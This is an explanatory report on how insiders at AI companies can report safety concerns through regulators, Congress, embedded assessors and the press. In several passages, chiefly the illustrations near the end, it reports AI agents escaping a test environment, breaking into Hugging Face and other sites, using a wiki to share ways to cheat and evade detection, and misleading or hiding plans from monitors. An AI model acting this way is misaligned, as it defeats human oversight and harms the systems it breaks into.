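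Even an approved employee's information may never reach the public. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule could prevent Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony that might embarrass it. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

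Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Slack messages would be especially useful for checking an insider's account because they could show what colleagues knew and when.

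In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI starting in early December. They may examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models, and OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can raise disputes with the committee.

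This gives Transluce a better route to the board than OpenAI's policy gives an ordinary employee. But the ban on publishing about internal models covers the systems that worried the employees who spoke to Axios in November. If Transluce confirmed their fears about a model OpenAI never released, the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

Goodfire is the least suitable of the four to receive a complaint, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this work resembles contract work for the company. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

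Embedded assessors may improve safety a great deal, since they can find problems that no employee has reported. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight. An assessor is currently more useful to an insider for checking evidence than for keeping a secret or forcing a decision.

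### California's attorney general and emergency office

California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline. OpenAI tells staff in its policy that they can use it to report violations of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety problems, without notifying the company first. State law requires the office to keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. The office can refer a report to another agency, so callers may want to ask who else will see it.

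Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the office has shown it will act against a frontier-AI company. It sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the week of the October dismissals and sued the company in November over the July Hugging Face break-in.

But that case doesn't show how the office would handle a tip, because the break-in was already public. If an insider warned about an unreleased model, the state's lawyers would have to work out what the test results meant and which records to request. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, argue that any agency receiving AI reports needs technical experts on its staff or readily available. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised information about reports from safety staff every year from January 2027. This should give the first official evidence of how they use this route.

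Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Normally every three months, large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally (Kodama and Chen 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). These summaries give the state some information about models that aren't available to the public.

The attorney general is a better recipient than the emergency office for an insider who knows that one of these summaries is misleading or that the company never reported an incident. Members of the public can report incidents to the office, but it is required to review only the companies' reports, and it can't impose fines. SB 53's special protection for warnings about a danger also doesn't list the office among its recipients.

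### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission opened an online whistleblower tool for reports to the office. People can report, receive updates and answer questions anonymously. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the tool, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel devoted to AI.

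Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and order them to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American agency has comparable powers designed for general-purpose AI.

The office also receives incident reports that an insider could help it check. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Kodama and Chen, the code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. If a company misses a deadline, the office may not know about the incident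 until an insider reports it.

The office has limited reach over models that stay inside a company. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. A company that sells a model in Europe still has duties throughout that model's development, but it could argue that a separate internal model falls outside the law. Employees who are most worried about unreleased systems might have more success reporting in California.

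It is too early to judge how quickly the office responds to tips, because its enforcement powers are only four months old. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend similar deadlines for AI reports elsewhere, because many potential whistleblowers stay silent when they expect nothing to happen.

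### The SEC

The SEC has much more experience with whistleblowers than any AI regulator. It accepts anonymous tips, though anonymous whistleblowers need a lawyer to be eligible for a reward. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, and its whistleblower programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to Beri and Baker.

An AI insider has to turn a safety concern into a securities complaint, usually by showing that the company misled investors about a risk. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn urged any insider with evidence of illegally misleading statements to file anonymously, as Whistleblower Network News' *Reports of Internal Reporting at OpenAI Usher in Opportunity for Employees* recounts.

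SEC complaints in technology cases have produced slow results or none that are visible. The SEC has announced no penalty over Haugen's complaints after five years, or over the July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements after more than two. An insider with evidence of fraud should still consider filing for the legal protection and possible reward, but a tip to the SEC is unlikely to stop a model release planned for next month.

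### Congressional committees

A congressional committee can subpoena a company, but a company can often ignore an individual member's letter without penalty. Koch recounts that members asked OpenAI whether its agents had been involved in other incidents, and that the company allegedly refused to tell them. A source approaching Congress should therefore find out whether the chair of the relevant committee is willing to use a subpoena.

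Confidentiality depends heavily on who receives the material, as Haugen learned when her SEC complaints reached *60 Minutes* through a congressional source. Congress also has less in-house technical expertise than it once did, because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The House does have an ombuds office for whistleblowers, which lists organisations that support them.

Congress can move quickly when a story is prominent. Haugen testified within weeks of the first article, and dozens of members responded to Coxon within three days. But neither disclosure has led to a federal law. Congress is more useful for getting answers on the record than for stopping an immediate danger.

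### What the White House accord adds

The White House accord's promise of an outside auditor or evaluator has already had some effect. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI described its embedded assessments as part of meeting its own commitments. According to Reuters, six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They also agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

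Insiders at Google, Meta and SpaceX could gain the most, if their auditors get enough access to check what employees tell them. But hiring an auditor doesn't automatically give employees the right to speak to the auditor in confidence. A company could meet the commitment while choosing which staff the auditor interviews, as OpenAI has done with Apollo. The January standards would help much more if they let any employee contact the auditor and required the auditor to report serious concerns to the board.

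The accord is also voluntary, so an auditor has no power to demand a missing record, and an employee has no legal remedy if the company breaks its promise.

### Should an insider report internally first?

The best reason to start inside the company is that it may be able to fix the problem immediately. A colleague may also know about a safeguard or later test that the insider has missed. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussions because, according to its policy, judging them requires a lot of context.

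Some evidence suggests that internal reporting works in other industries. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. The reports may have helped them fix problems early, but well-run companies may also be better at both encouraging reports and obeying the law.

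According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received its awards had first raised the problem inside their organisation. This figure is little help in estimating how often internal reporting works, because people whose employers fixed the problem had less reason to go to the SEC.

The argument against reporting internally first is that the company may identify and punish the employee, or prepare its defence before an outsider sees the evidence. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because if most whistleblowers start internally, they will make up most retaliation cases even if the risks are the same.

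The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially when company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must serve the company's interests. OpenAI reduces this problem by giving its Compliance team the central role, but AIWI could not tell how independent that team is from the legal department and executives.

The known AI cases are also discouraging. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI formally warned him for taking a security memo to its board, and the company dropped its restrictive exit terms only after a reporter exposed them. But this record leaves out most successes, because an engineer who persuades a manager to delay a launch rarely makes the news.

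Internal reporting therefore makes most sense when leaders probably don't know about the problem and would want to fix it. It makes much less sense when they know and have chosen to go ahead, or when someone might destroy the evidence. An insider can also report to the company and a regulator at the same time, so that the company has a chance to act but the decision isn't left entirely to its leaders.

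AIWI recommends speaking to an independent lawyer before either step. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask technical experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could help someone who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming or routine. Anyone who then reports internally should decide in advance how long to wait, because OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for completing its review of a safety concern.

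## How could an AI insider work with the press today?

An insider who finds no suitable official recipient, or who has waited too long for one to act, can still go to a journalist. American law protects the journalist's right to publish far better than it protects the source. Proof may be a bigger obstacle than the law, because many of the most serious claims about frontier AI concern models that outsiders can't test.

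### Checking a claim about an unreleased model

Haugen's slide about teenage girls and body image was simple to check once someone had the full survey. Anyone with basic training in statistics could ask how many girls had answered and how Facebook had chosen them. A test result from an AI company needs more context and goes out of date faster. Suppose an insider has a page showing that an unreleased model broke into a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. A reporter would need to know:

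- which version of the model the company tested, since it can change within weeks;
- whether the usual safeguards were on;
- what tools, hints and time the testers gave the model;
- who, or what software, decided that an attempt had succeeded;
- whether the company has since fixed the problem or dropped its plans to release the model.

The number of attempts also matters. If the company replies that a newer version failed all 20 times, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one in 20 such tests.

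Authentic documents are the best starting point, but looking authentic now proves little, because anyone can use a language model to write a fake memo full of company jargon. A reporter can compare dates and project names with public information, and ask a second insider to describe the document before showing it to them. Without documents, the reporter needs several independent witnesses.

Reporters can't verify some claims. Farrell quotes a researcher who told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That is a prediction, so a newspaper can only report who believes it and why. But test logs could confirm the Axios sources' claim that some models had already written misleading explanations for their monitors.

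Few newsrooms can judge such logs without outside specialists. Many of the best-qualified specialists work for a competitor, own shares in an AI company or have signed an evaluation contract that limits what they can say, so it is safer to consult two reviewers with different interests than to rely on one. The reviewers may not need to see the whole document, since a reporter can describe the test and ask what could make the result misleading.

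The newsroom must also give the company a fair chance to respond, because the company may know about a later test or a mistake in the first one. But detailed questions can reveal the source. Thousands of Facebook employees could open many of the files Haugen copied, while only a small team may know how an unreleased model performed in a particular test. The reporter and source should agree beforehand on which details to put to the company.

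Finally, a lawyer reviews the story for libel and asks how the newsroom got its material. Under American law, a public figure who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, so careful checking also protects the newspaper.

### What can a newspaper publish?

The US Supreme Court's *Bartnicki* decision generally protects journalists who publish truthful information of public concern, even if the source broke the law to get it. That protection can depend on the journalist's own role in obtaining the information. *A Journalist's Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained* (Clary, Griffin and colleagues) cites a 2019 ruling in which a federal court distinguished between asking for documents that someone has already stolen, which the First Amendment protects, and asking someone to steal them. In 2000, another court held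 that a television station could be liable because its reporter had advised a source on how to make illegal recordings.

A reporter can still press an AI employee for confidential information. A California appeals court ruled in 1986 that persuading sources to share such information is a routine part of newsgathering. But a reporter who told the employee which files to take would be in a much weaker legal position.

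The Supreme Court left open whether the same protection covers trade secrets. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, although Ford said they contained trade secrets. Four years later, the California Supreme Court gave less protection to publishing code that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. Clary and colleagues read that decision as denying protection to trade secrets that are not of public concern. A report that a company released a model after it failed a safety test would be much easier to defend than an article explaining how to copy the company's training method.

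None of this gives the source a right to disclose. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that a congressman had no First Amendment right to give reporters an illegal recording of a phone call, because he had accepted a duty of confidentiality as a member of the House ethics committee. An employee of an AI company isn't a public official, but the company could make a similar argument based on an NDA. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

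Ganz and Koch want the law to protect employees who go public about an imminent and material danger. They call such protection unprecedented in the United States, which is true for most private employers. But the law for federal employees offers a model, since Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, won her job back after speaking to the *Washington Post*. Ganz and Koch also point out that many AI workers are not US citizens, and that someone who loses a job may lose the visa that depends on it. For these workers, signing an article could put a visa at risk as well as a salary.

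### Can a reporter keep a source's name secret?

Congress has never passed a shield law that would let journalists refuse to identify their sources in federal cases, though most states have shield laws of their own. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that reporters have no constitutional right to refuse to testify before a grand jury. Most federal appeals courts recognise a limited privilege in other proceedings, where judges weigh the reporter's need for secrecy against the other side's need for the information.

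California has one of the stronger shield laws, and it has survived a challenge from a technology company. In 2006 a state appeals court stopped Apple from forcing online journalists and their email provider to reveal who had leaked its plans for an unreleased product. An AI company might try to avoid that law by suing in federal court under federal trade-secret law. State shield laws probably don't apply in cases based on federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the reporter would have to rely on the limited federal privilege.

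Federal prosecutors now have more freedom to pursue reporters' sources. Starting in 2021, Justice Department policy largely barred them from seeking journalists' records or testimony in leak investigations. The attorney general's memo *Updated Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) withdrew those limits that April, and a new regulation followed a week later.

The Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) lets the attorney general approve subpoenas, court orders and search warrants aimed at journalists. Prosecutors should first try to get the information in other ways and have reason to think it is essential. If they obtain a reporter's records from a phone or internet company, they can sometimes wait up to 90 days before telling the reporter. The department wrote the rule mainly to protect government information, but it also covers other criminal investigations,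 so prosecutors could use it in a case about trade secrets stolen from an AI company.

### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covers the federal workforce. They told her she was not the target of their investigation, which concerned Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor later charged with giving her classified information. According to *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, no earlier national-security leak investigation had involved a search of a journalist's home. The committee filed a brief supporting Natanson.

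The agents took Natanson's phone, two laptops, a portable drive, an audio recorder and a watch. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, records that she had received information from more than 1,200 confidential sources in the previous year. As few as a handful of the documents on her devices may have been relevant to the contractor's case.

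In February a magistrate judge ruled that the court, not the Justice Department, would search the devices and that Natanson should get back everything the warrant didn't cover. He criticised prosecutors for not mentioning the Privacy Protection Act, a 1980 law that restricts searches for journalists' material, when they applied for the warrant. He also called their suggestion that she buy new equipment and start again "unjust and unreasonable", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Washington Post reporter's home searched by FBI, devices seized* (2026). A second judge upheld his decision in May.

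The court rulings limited the damage, but hundreds of people who had nothing to do with the case still had reason to worry about being identified. Encrypted messaging had not prevented this, and prosecutors used the pair's choice of an encrypted app, and their decision to delete messages after a day, to help justify the warrant. Most large newsrooms offer encrypted messaging and an anonymous submission system, which make interception harder but can't stop someone from seizing a reporter's devices.

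Other cases in 2026 have also gone partly in journalists' favour. The Justice Department reportedly withdrew subpoenas to several reporters in June and July after their newspapers challenged them. In November a federal appeals court blocked an order requiring LinkedIn to hand over data about a group of journalists, because it would have exposed unrelated sources. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court blocks broad demand for journalist records in leak investigation* (2026) notes that a lower court can still approve a narrower order. The ruling is relevant to technology companies because Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* used LinkedIn to contact Facebook employees.

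Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Becca Balint have proposed strengthening the Privacy Protection Act. Their bill would create a way to exclude illegally seized records from a case and would clarify that the Act covers files stored online, according to Wyden's office (2026).

### Company secrets and classified material

For most AI insiders, the employer is a more immediate threat than the FBI. A company can't get a search warrant, but it controls its own accounts and computers, can question staff, and can sue someone it suspects. It can also ask prosecutors to investigate trade secret theft, which is a federal crime.

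An employee who works on a classified government project faces much greater legal risk. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, as Snowden's case shows, and a support organisation can't make a classified leak lawful. Publishers face some risk too. Clary and colleagues report that the Justice Department has long claimed that the Act applies to journalists, though no court has decided whether prosecutors can use it to punish them for publishing. An insider who isn't sure whether a document is classified should ask a lawyer with the right security clearance before showing it to anyone else.

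### Britain and the European Union

British courts can stop a newspaper from publishing confidential information, which the *Guardian* feared would happen during the Snowden reporting. But they must normally let journalists protect their sources unless identifying them is necessary for justice, national security or the prevention of crime or disorder.

William Goodwin, a trainee reporter on *The Engineer*, tested that protection after a source told him about a software company's financial troubles. The company won an injunction against the story, and British judges fined Goodwin £5,000 for refusing to name the source. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the order to name the source had violated his freedom of expression, reasoning that the injunction already gave the company most of the protection it needed. A reporter investigating Google DeepMind in London could therefore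 be barred from publishing a story but still keep the source's name secret. In cases involving official secrets, the journalist can also be prosecuted, and British law offers no public-interest defence.

EU law is more favourable to disclosures of company secrets. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 makes exceptions for press freedom and for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has restricted governments' power to make journalists identify sources. Governments need a strong public-interest reason and, usually, advance approval from a judge or another independent authority. National courts still have to apply these rules, and an American employee can't rely on them at home just because a European newspaper publishes the story.

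### Choosing a form of press partnership

The five realistic options differ mainly in how much evidence readers see and how much control the insider gives up.

| Form | Main advantage | Main weakness | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background source for one reporter | Keeps the insider's name out of print | Readers can't judge the source | Axios on unreleased models |
| Documented exclusive | Hard for the company to deny | Copies may lead back to the source | Vox on OpenAI's exit agreements |
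| Consortium | Several newsrooms can share checking and resist pressure | Slow to organise, with more copies to protect | None known |
| Signed essay or interview | Lets the insider explain their reasoning | Reveals the author's name | David Robinson in *The Atlantic* |
| Social media post, then interviews | Fast and under the insider's control | Nobody checks it first | Jacob Coxon on X |

A background conversation commits the insider to less than any other form of working with the press, and it can lead to the others later. But reporters differ on what "on background" and "off the record" mean, so the insider should agree on the terms before saying anything important, including whether the reporter can reveal the insider's identity to an editor.

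An exclusive backed by documents takes longer to publish than an online post, and the reporter may decide that the evidence isn't strong enough. The insider then loses time but may avoid making a serious mistake in public. A consortium of news outlets makes sense for a large archive that concerns several countries, but sharing two pages of test results with one would mostly increase the number of people who could leak them.

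An insider can publish a signed essay without revealing any secrets. Koch and two co-authors based their criticism of OpenAI largely on public statements, company documents and news reports, including reports that its agents had attacked an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. This avoids many legal problems, but it gives readers more of an argument than new evidence. A social media post can make the same argument faster, and Coxon showed how many people one can reach. The insider should still ask a lawyer and a technically competent friend outside the company to read the essay or post before it's published, because corrections rarely reach as many people as the original.

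The choice of newsroom also matters. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, while Axios, Vox Media, *The Atlantic* and the *Wall Street Journal*'s owner have signed business deals with the company. The deals don't seem to have prevented critical coverage. Vox Media announced its deal 12 days after Vox's first story on the exit agreements, and Axios published its investigation of unreleased models after accepting OpenAI's money. An insider can still reasonably ask an editor about any deal or lawsuit, since the company will probably mention a lawsuit if it wants to discredit the story.

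### Support organisations

Four nonprofits are particularly relevant to AI insiders. They depend at least partly on grants and donations, so insiders usually pay nothing, but none can promise to take every case.

AIWI specialises in frontier AI. Its Contact Hub directs insiders to lawyers, many of whom work for free, and it offers advice on digital privacy and grants towards their defence. AIWI doesn't represent insiders itself. Someone deciding whether to approach a reporter can also use its Third Opinion service. Ganz and Koch describe AIWI as independent but don't say who funds it.

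Psst, which Amber Scorah co-founded, tries to help insiders avoid being the only witness. An insider can leave information in an encrypted "digital safe", and Psst looks for other people who have reported something similar. Its lawyers can then help them decide together what to do. This could give a newsroom the independent sources it needs and leave each person less exposed than if they acted alone. But Psst may never find a match, especially when only a few people know about a problem, so the safe is a poor choice for an urgent warning.

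The Signals Network, founded in 2017 by the French entrepreneur Gilles Raymond, has more experience with the press and works with news organisations in several countries. It offers whistleblowers legal, psychological, security and media support, and concentrates on people whose disclosures serve the public interest. It can't give them legal protection that their own country doesn't provide.

Whistleblower Aid, which represented Haugen and Peiter Zatko, provides lawyers directly and has the most experience of combining complaints to regulators with national news coverage. Its donors have included Pierre Omidyar's foundation. It helps people make lawful disclosures and doesn't accept classified documents from the public. Haugen had doubts about whether it suited her, which is a good reason to speak to more than one organisation.

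An insider should ask each of them who pays for its work and whether any large donor has a stake in an AI company. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. The insider may also want to ask who will hear the story, because legal privilege generally protects a confidential conversation with a lawyer about legal advice but may not protect the same conversation with a campaigner or press adviser.

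### What should stay out of print?

Readers need to know what a company found, when it found it, who knew and what they decided, but not how to cause the harm. A reporter can write that a model gave accurate help with a biological weapon, and that two specialists confirmed this, without printing the steps. The source shouldn't hand over those steps either if a description will do, because every extra copy creates a risk.

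Newsrooms have no good reason to publish model weights. Once weights are online, nobody can take them back, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model without its safeguards. Security flaws are different because the danger often passes when the company fixes them. Google's security researchers normally give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and a newspaper could set a similar deadline. The newspaper should also withhold the exact questions in a test for dangerous capabilities, since future models might learn the answers from the article.

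In the United States, editors usually make the final decision about what to publish, but in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The law it relied on can restrict nuclear-weapon designs even if nobody took them from a government file, so a newsroom would need specialist legal advice before printing an AI model's answers about such designs.

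Editors should listen to the company and to officials but not let either decide alone. Both may want to hide embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows how much can be removed for commercial reasons. Independent specialists are a better check, though they also disagree with one another. In 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between ferrets. After the researchers revised their papers, the board supported publishing both, one of them by a vote of 12 to 6.

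The hardest cases are those where the evidence itself is dangerous to publish, such as a log showing exactly how a model escaped from a test. A newsroom could show the log to two specialists, publish their conclusions and tell readers what it withheld. If the flaw hasn't been fixed, the editor should make sure someone who can fix it has the full details before the story appears.

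## Which route suits which kind of AI concern?

The best route depends mainly on whether anyone has broken a rule and whether the information is classified. An insider who can point to a broken promise or a hidden incident can go to California's attorney general with fairly strong protection. Someone who only believes that a model is dangerous has weaker protection and may find that nobody has a duty to act. On classified projects, very few people can lawfully hear the concern.

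The four illustrative cases below each involve an imaginary employee in California, but the first and third draw on real events of 2026.

### Illustration one: a company breaks its published safety framework

Suppose an AI company has promised to rate every new model for the risk that people might lose control of it. An engineer on the safety team learns that the company has released a model without a rating.

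*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar accusation against OpenAI from outsiders. In a framework published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the AI industry, pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for its releases since then, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

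The Midas Project could see that OpenAI had not published the ratings, but not why, or whether staff had rated the models privately. An insider could answer both questions. The most useful evidence would be the checklist staff used to approve the release and any message in which someone noticed the gap. These are records of decisions, so the insider could hand them over without revealing how the models work.

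Starting inside the company makes sense, because someone may have forgotten the rating and could complete it within days. If managers already know, the attorney general is the obvious person to tell. The engineer would have good protection, since a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. The engineer wouldn't need to show that the model is dangerous.

A reporter could add pressure without receiving anything confidential, because anyone can compare a company's framework with what it publishes about its models. But the engineer would have little protection for suggesting the story.

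This plan could fail if the promise is vague. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But a broken promise can still support a claim under other laws. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, as part of a claim that it misled the public. The first page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

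### Illustration two: a model seems dangerous but nobody has broken a rule

A researcher finds that a new internal model often hides its plans from the software that monitors it. The company's framework doesn't mention this problem. Executives want to continue training and have already admitted in public that their newest models are harder to monitor.

The researcher's lawyer should first check whether the company really has obeyed every rule, because the law on new technology is often unclear. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts decided whether it was legal, other sites were using slightly different technology, and the legal dispute over those sites lasted until 2005. If the AI company has told customers that it can reliably monitor its models, the researcher may be able to report a false statement as well as a danger.

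If the lawyer finds no violation, the researcher's protection under SB 53 depends on having a safety role and on showing a risk of catastrophe. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who warned the government that the company's test models might break out, before they did so in July 2026. Some safety staff could have relied on SB 53, but the real breach, as far as anyone has reported, injured nobody and did much less than $1 billion in damage. The employee would have needed to explain how a similar escape could cause a catastrophe, for example if the agents attacked a hospital network or a power grid.

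A prediction is easier to take seriously when it comes with a record of something that has happened. A report that "the model hid its plans in 30 of 200 tests, a colleague got the same result, and training resumes on Monday" is more useful to an official than a warning that "this model could kill us all," because it includes results to check and a deadline.

The attorney general is still the best outside recipient for a covered employee, and a researcher based in New York would have broader protection. But the state's lawyers might agree that the model is worrying and still have no law to enforce. The internal route therefore deserves more effort here than in the other cases. An employee could, for example, ask the company's safety committee to record its decision and reasons in writing. That record would make it difficult for executives to say that nobody warned them if the model later causes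 harm.

The press could help by reporting how the company made its decision, since the danger may already be well known. A signed essay that reveals no secrets is the safest way to go public, though the company could still fire its author. Either approach could fail if readers see only another disagreement between experts.

### Illustration three: a company keeps a serious incident quiet

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Without being instructed to, hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

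Hugging Face, the victim, made the first disclosure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run entirely by AI agents, but the company did not know whose model they used. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own. In its August technical report, OpenAI revealed that staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| When it happened (2026) | Event | How the public learned of it |
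|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a message board the agents had improvised; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI, 26 August |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| From May | Agents take over a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
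| Date not given | An agent gains access to an Australian government health database | News reports, 23 September |
| Dates not given | OpenAI loses control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California's complaint, 16 November |

OpenAI says it announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it. If so, its main failure was missing the earlier warnings rather than hiding the breach. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the importance of the message board, and tests resumed two days later. An employee might have prevented the attack by taking the May observations to those leaders.

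The German wiki is a better example of an incident that a company kept quiet. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes how Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which used the site to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding detection. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an inquiry, and said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach. Koch quotes Sam Altman's later answer about OpenAI's delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

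An employee might learn that the company has traced another break-in to its agents and decided not to announce it. SB 53 may not require the company to report the incident if nobody was injured. The reporting duty covers some cases of models deceiving their developer, but Kodama and Chen note that it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's July test measured hacking ability, and the company found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether the duty applied. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

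Europe's rules may not settle the matter either, because they may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blamed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

The employee can go to the attorney general without resolving these questions, because California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by their company. An unauthorised break-in may also violate computer-crime laws.

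An insider could help the state a great deal by telling it which records to demand. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The insider could tell investigators when the company opened an internal inquiry, who led it and what staff call the incident. This would be safer than copying a large set of files, and probably more useful.

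The victim could act even faster, by changing its passwords and fixing the vulnerability the agents used. But California's whistleblower laws don't protect an employee who tips off another company. The employee should therefore press managers to notify the victim, or tell the attorney general that nobody has notified it.

Reporters are more useful for a break-in than in most AI cases, because a break-in leaves evidence outside the company. Von Arx and Byrd worked from public edits and server logs, and Reuters added what insiders knew about OpenAI's response. Anyone who finds such evidence should save copies quickly, because it can be deleted, and the wiki's moderator had begun deleting the agents' pages in June. Reuters and the researchers refused to show OpenAI their report before publication, which kept them in control of the timing but let OpenAI say it had no chance to respond to the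 findings.

The plan could fail if only a few people know about the incident, because the company could easily identify the source. Lawyers often direct such investigations, and legal privilege may protect some of the records. The employee's own lawyer should consider this before anyone hands over a document.

### Illustration four: the concern arises in classified work

Suppose an engineer at an AI company helps an intelligence agency use an AI model to choose surveillance targets, and finds that the model repeatedly picks the wrong people. Almost everything about the project is classified.

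The main lawful route is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which covers contractors as well as government employees. The engineer can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law, to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within the government. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the engineer can approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency and follow its instructions for contacting them securely.

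For military work outside intelligence, the engineer can report a concern to the Defense Department's inspector general or to the armed services committees in Congress, which oversee the department. The law for defence contractors protects these reports, but it doesn't allow anyone to give classified information to someone who lacks the right clearance.

Protection for intelligence whistleblowers has improved since Snowden's disclosures. In 2014 Congress wrote into law safeguards against retaliation such as the loss of a security clearance, and it later extended them to contractors like Snowden. However, an intelligence worker who faces retaliation generally has to seek help from inspectors general and agency leaders rather than sue.

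The 1998 law also excludes disagreements about public policy. An engineer who finds the model breaking the agency's own rules has a strong complaint, but one who objects to an approved program is in much the same position as Snowden, who thought the rules themselves were wrong.

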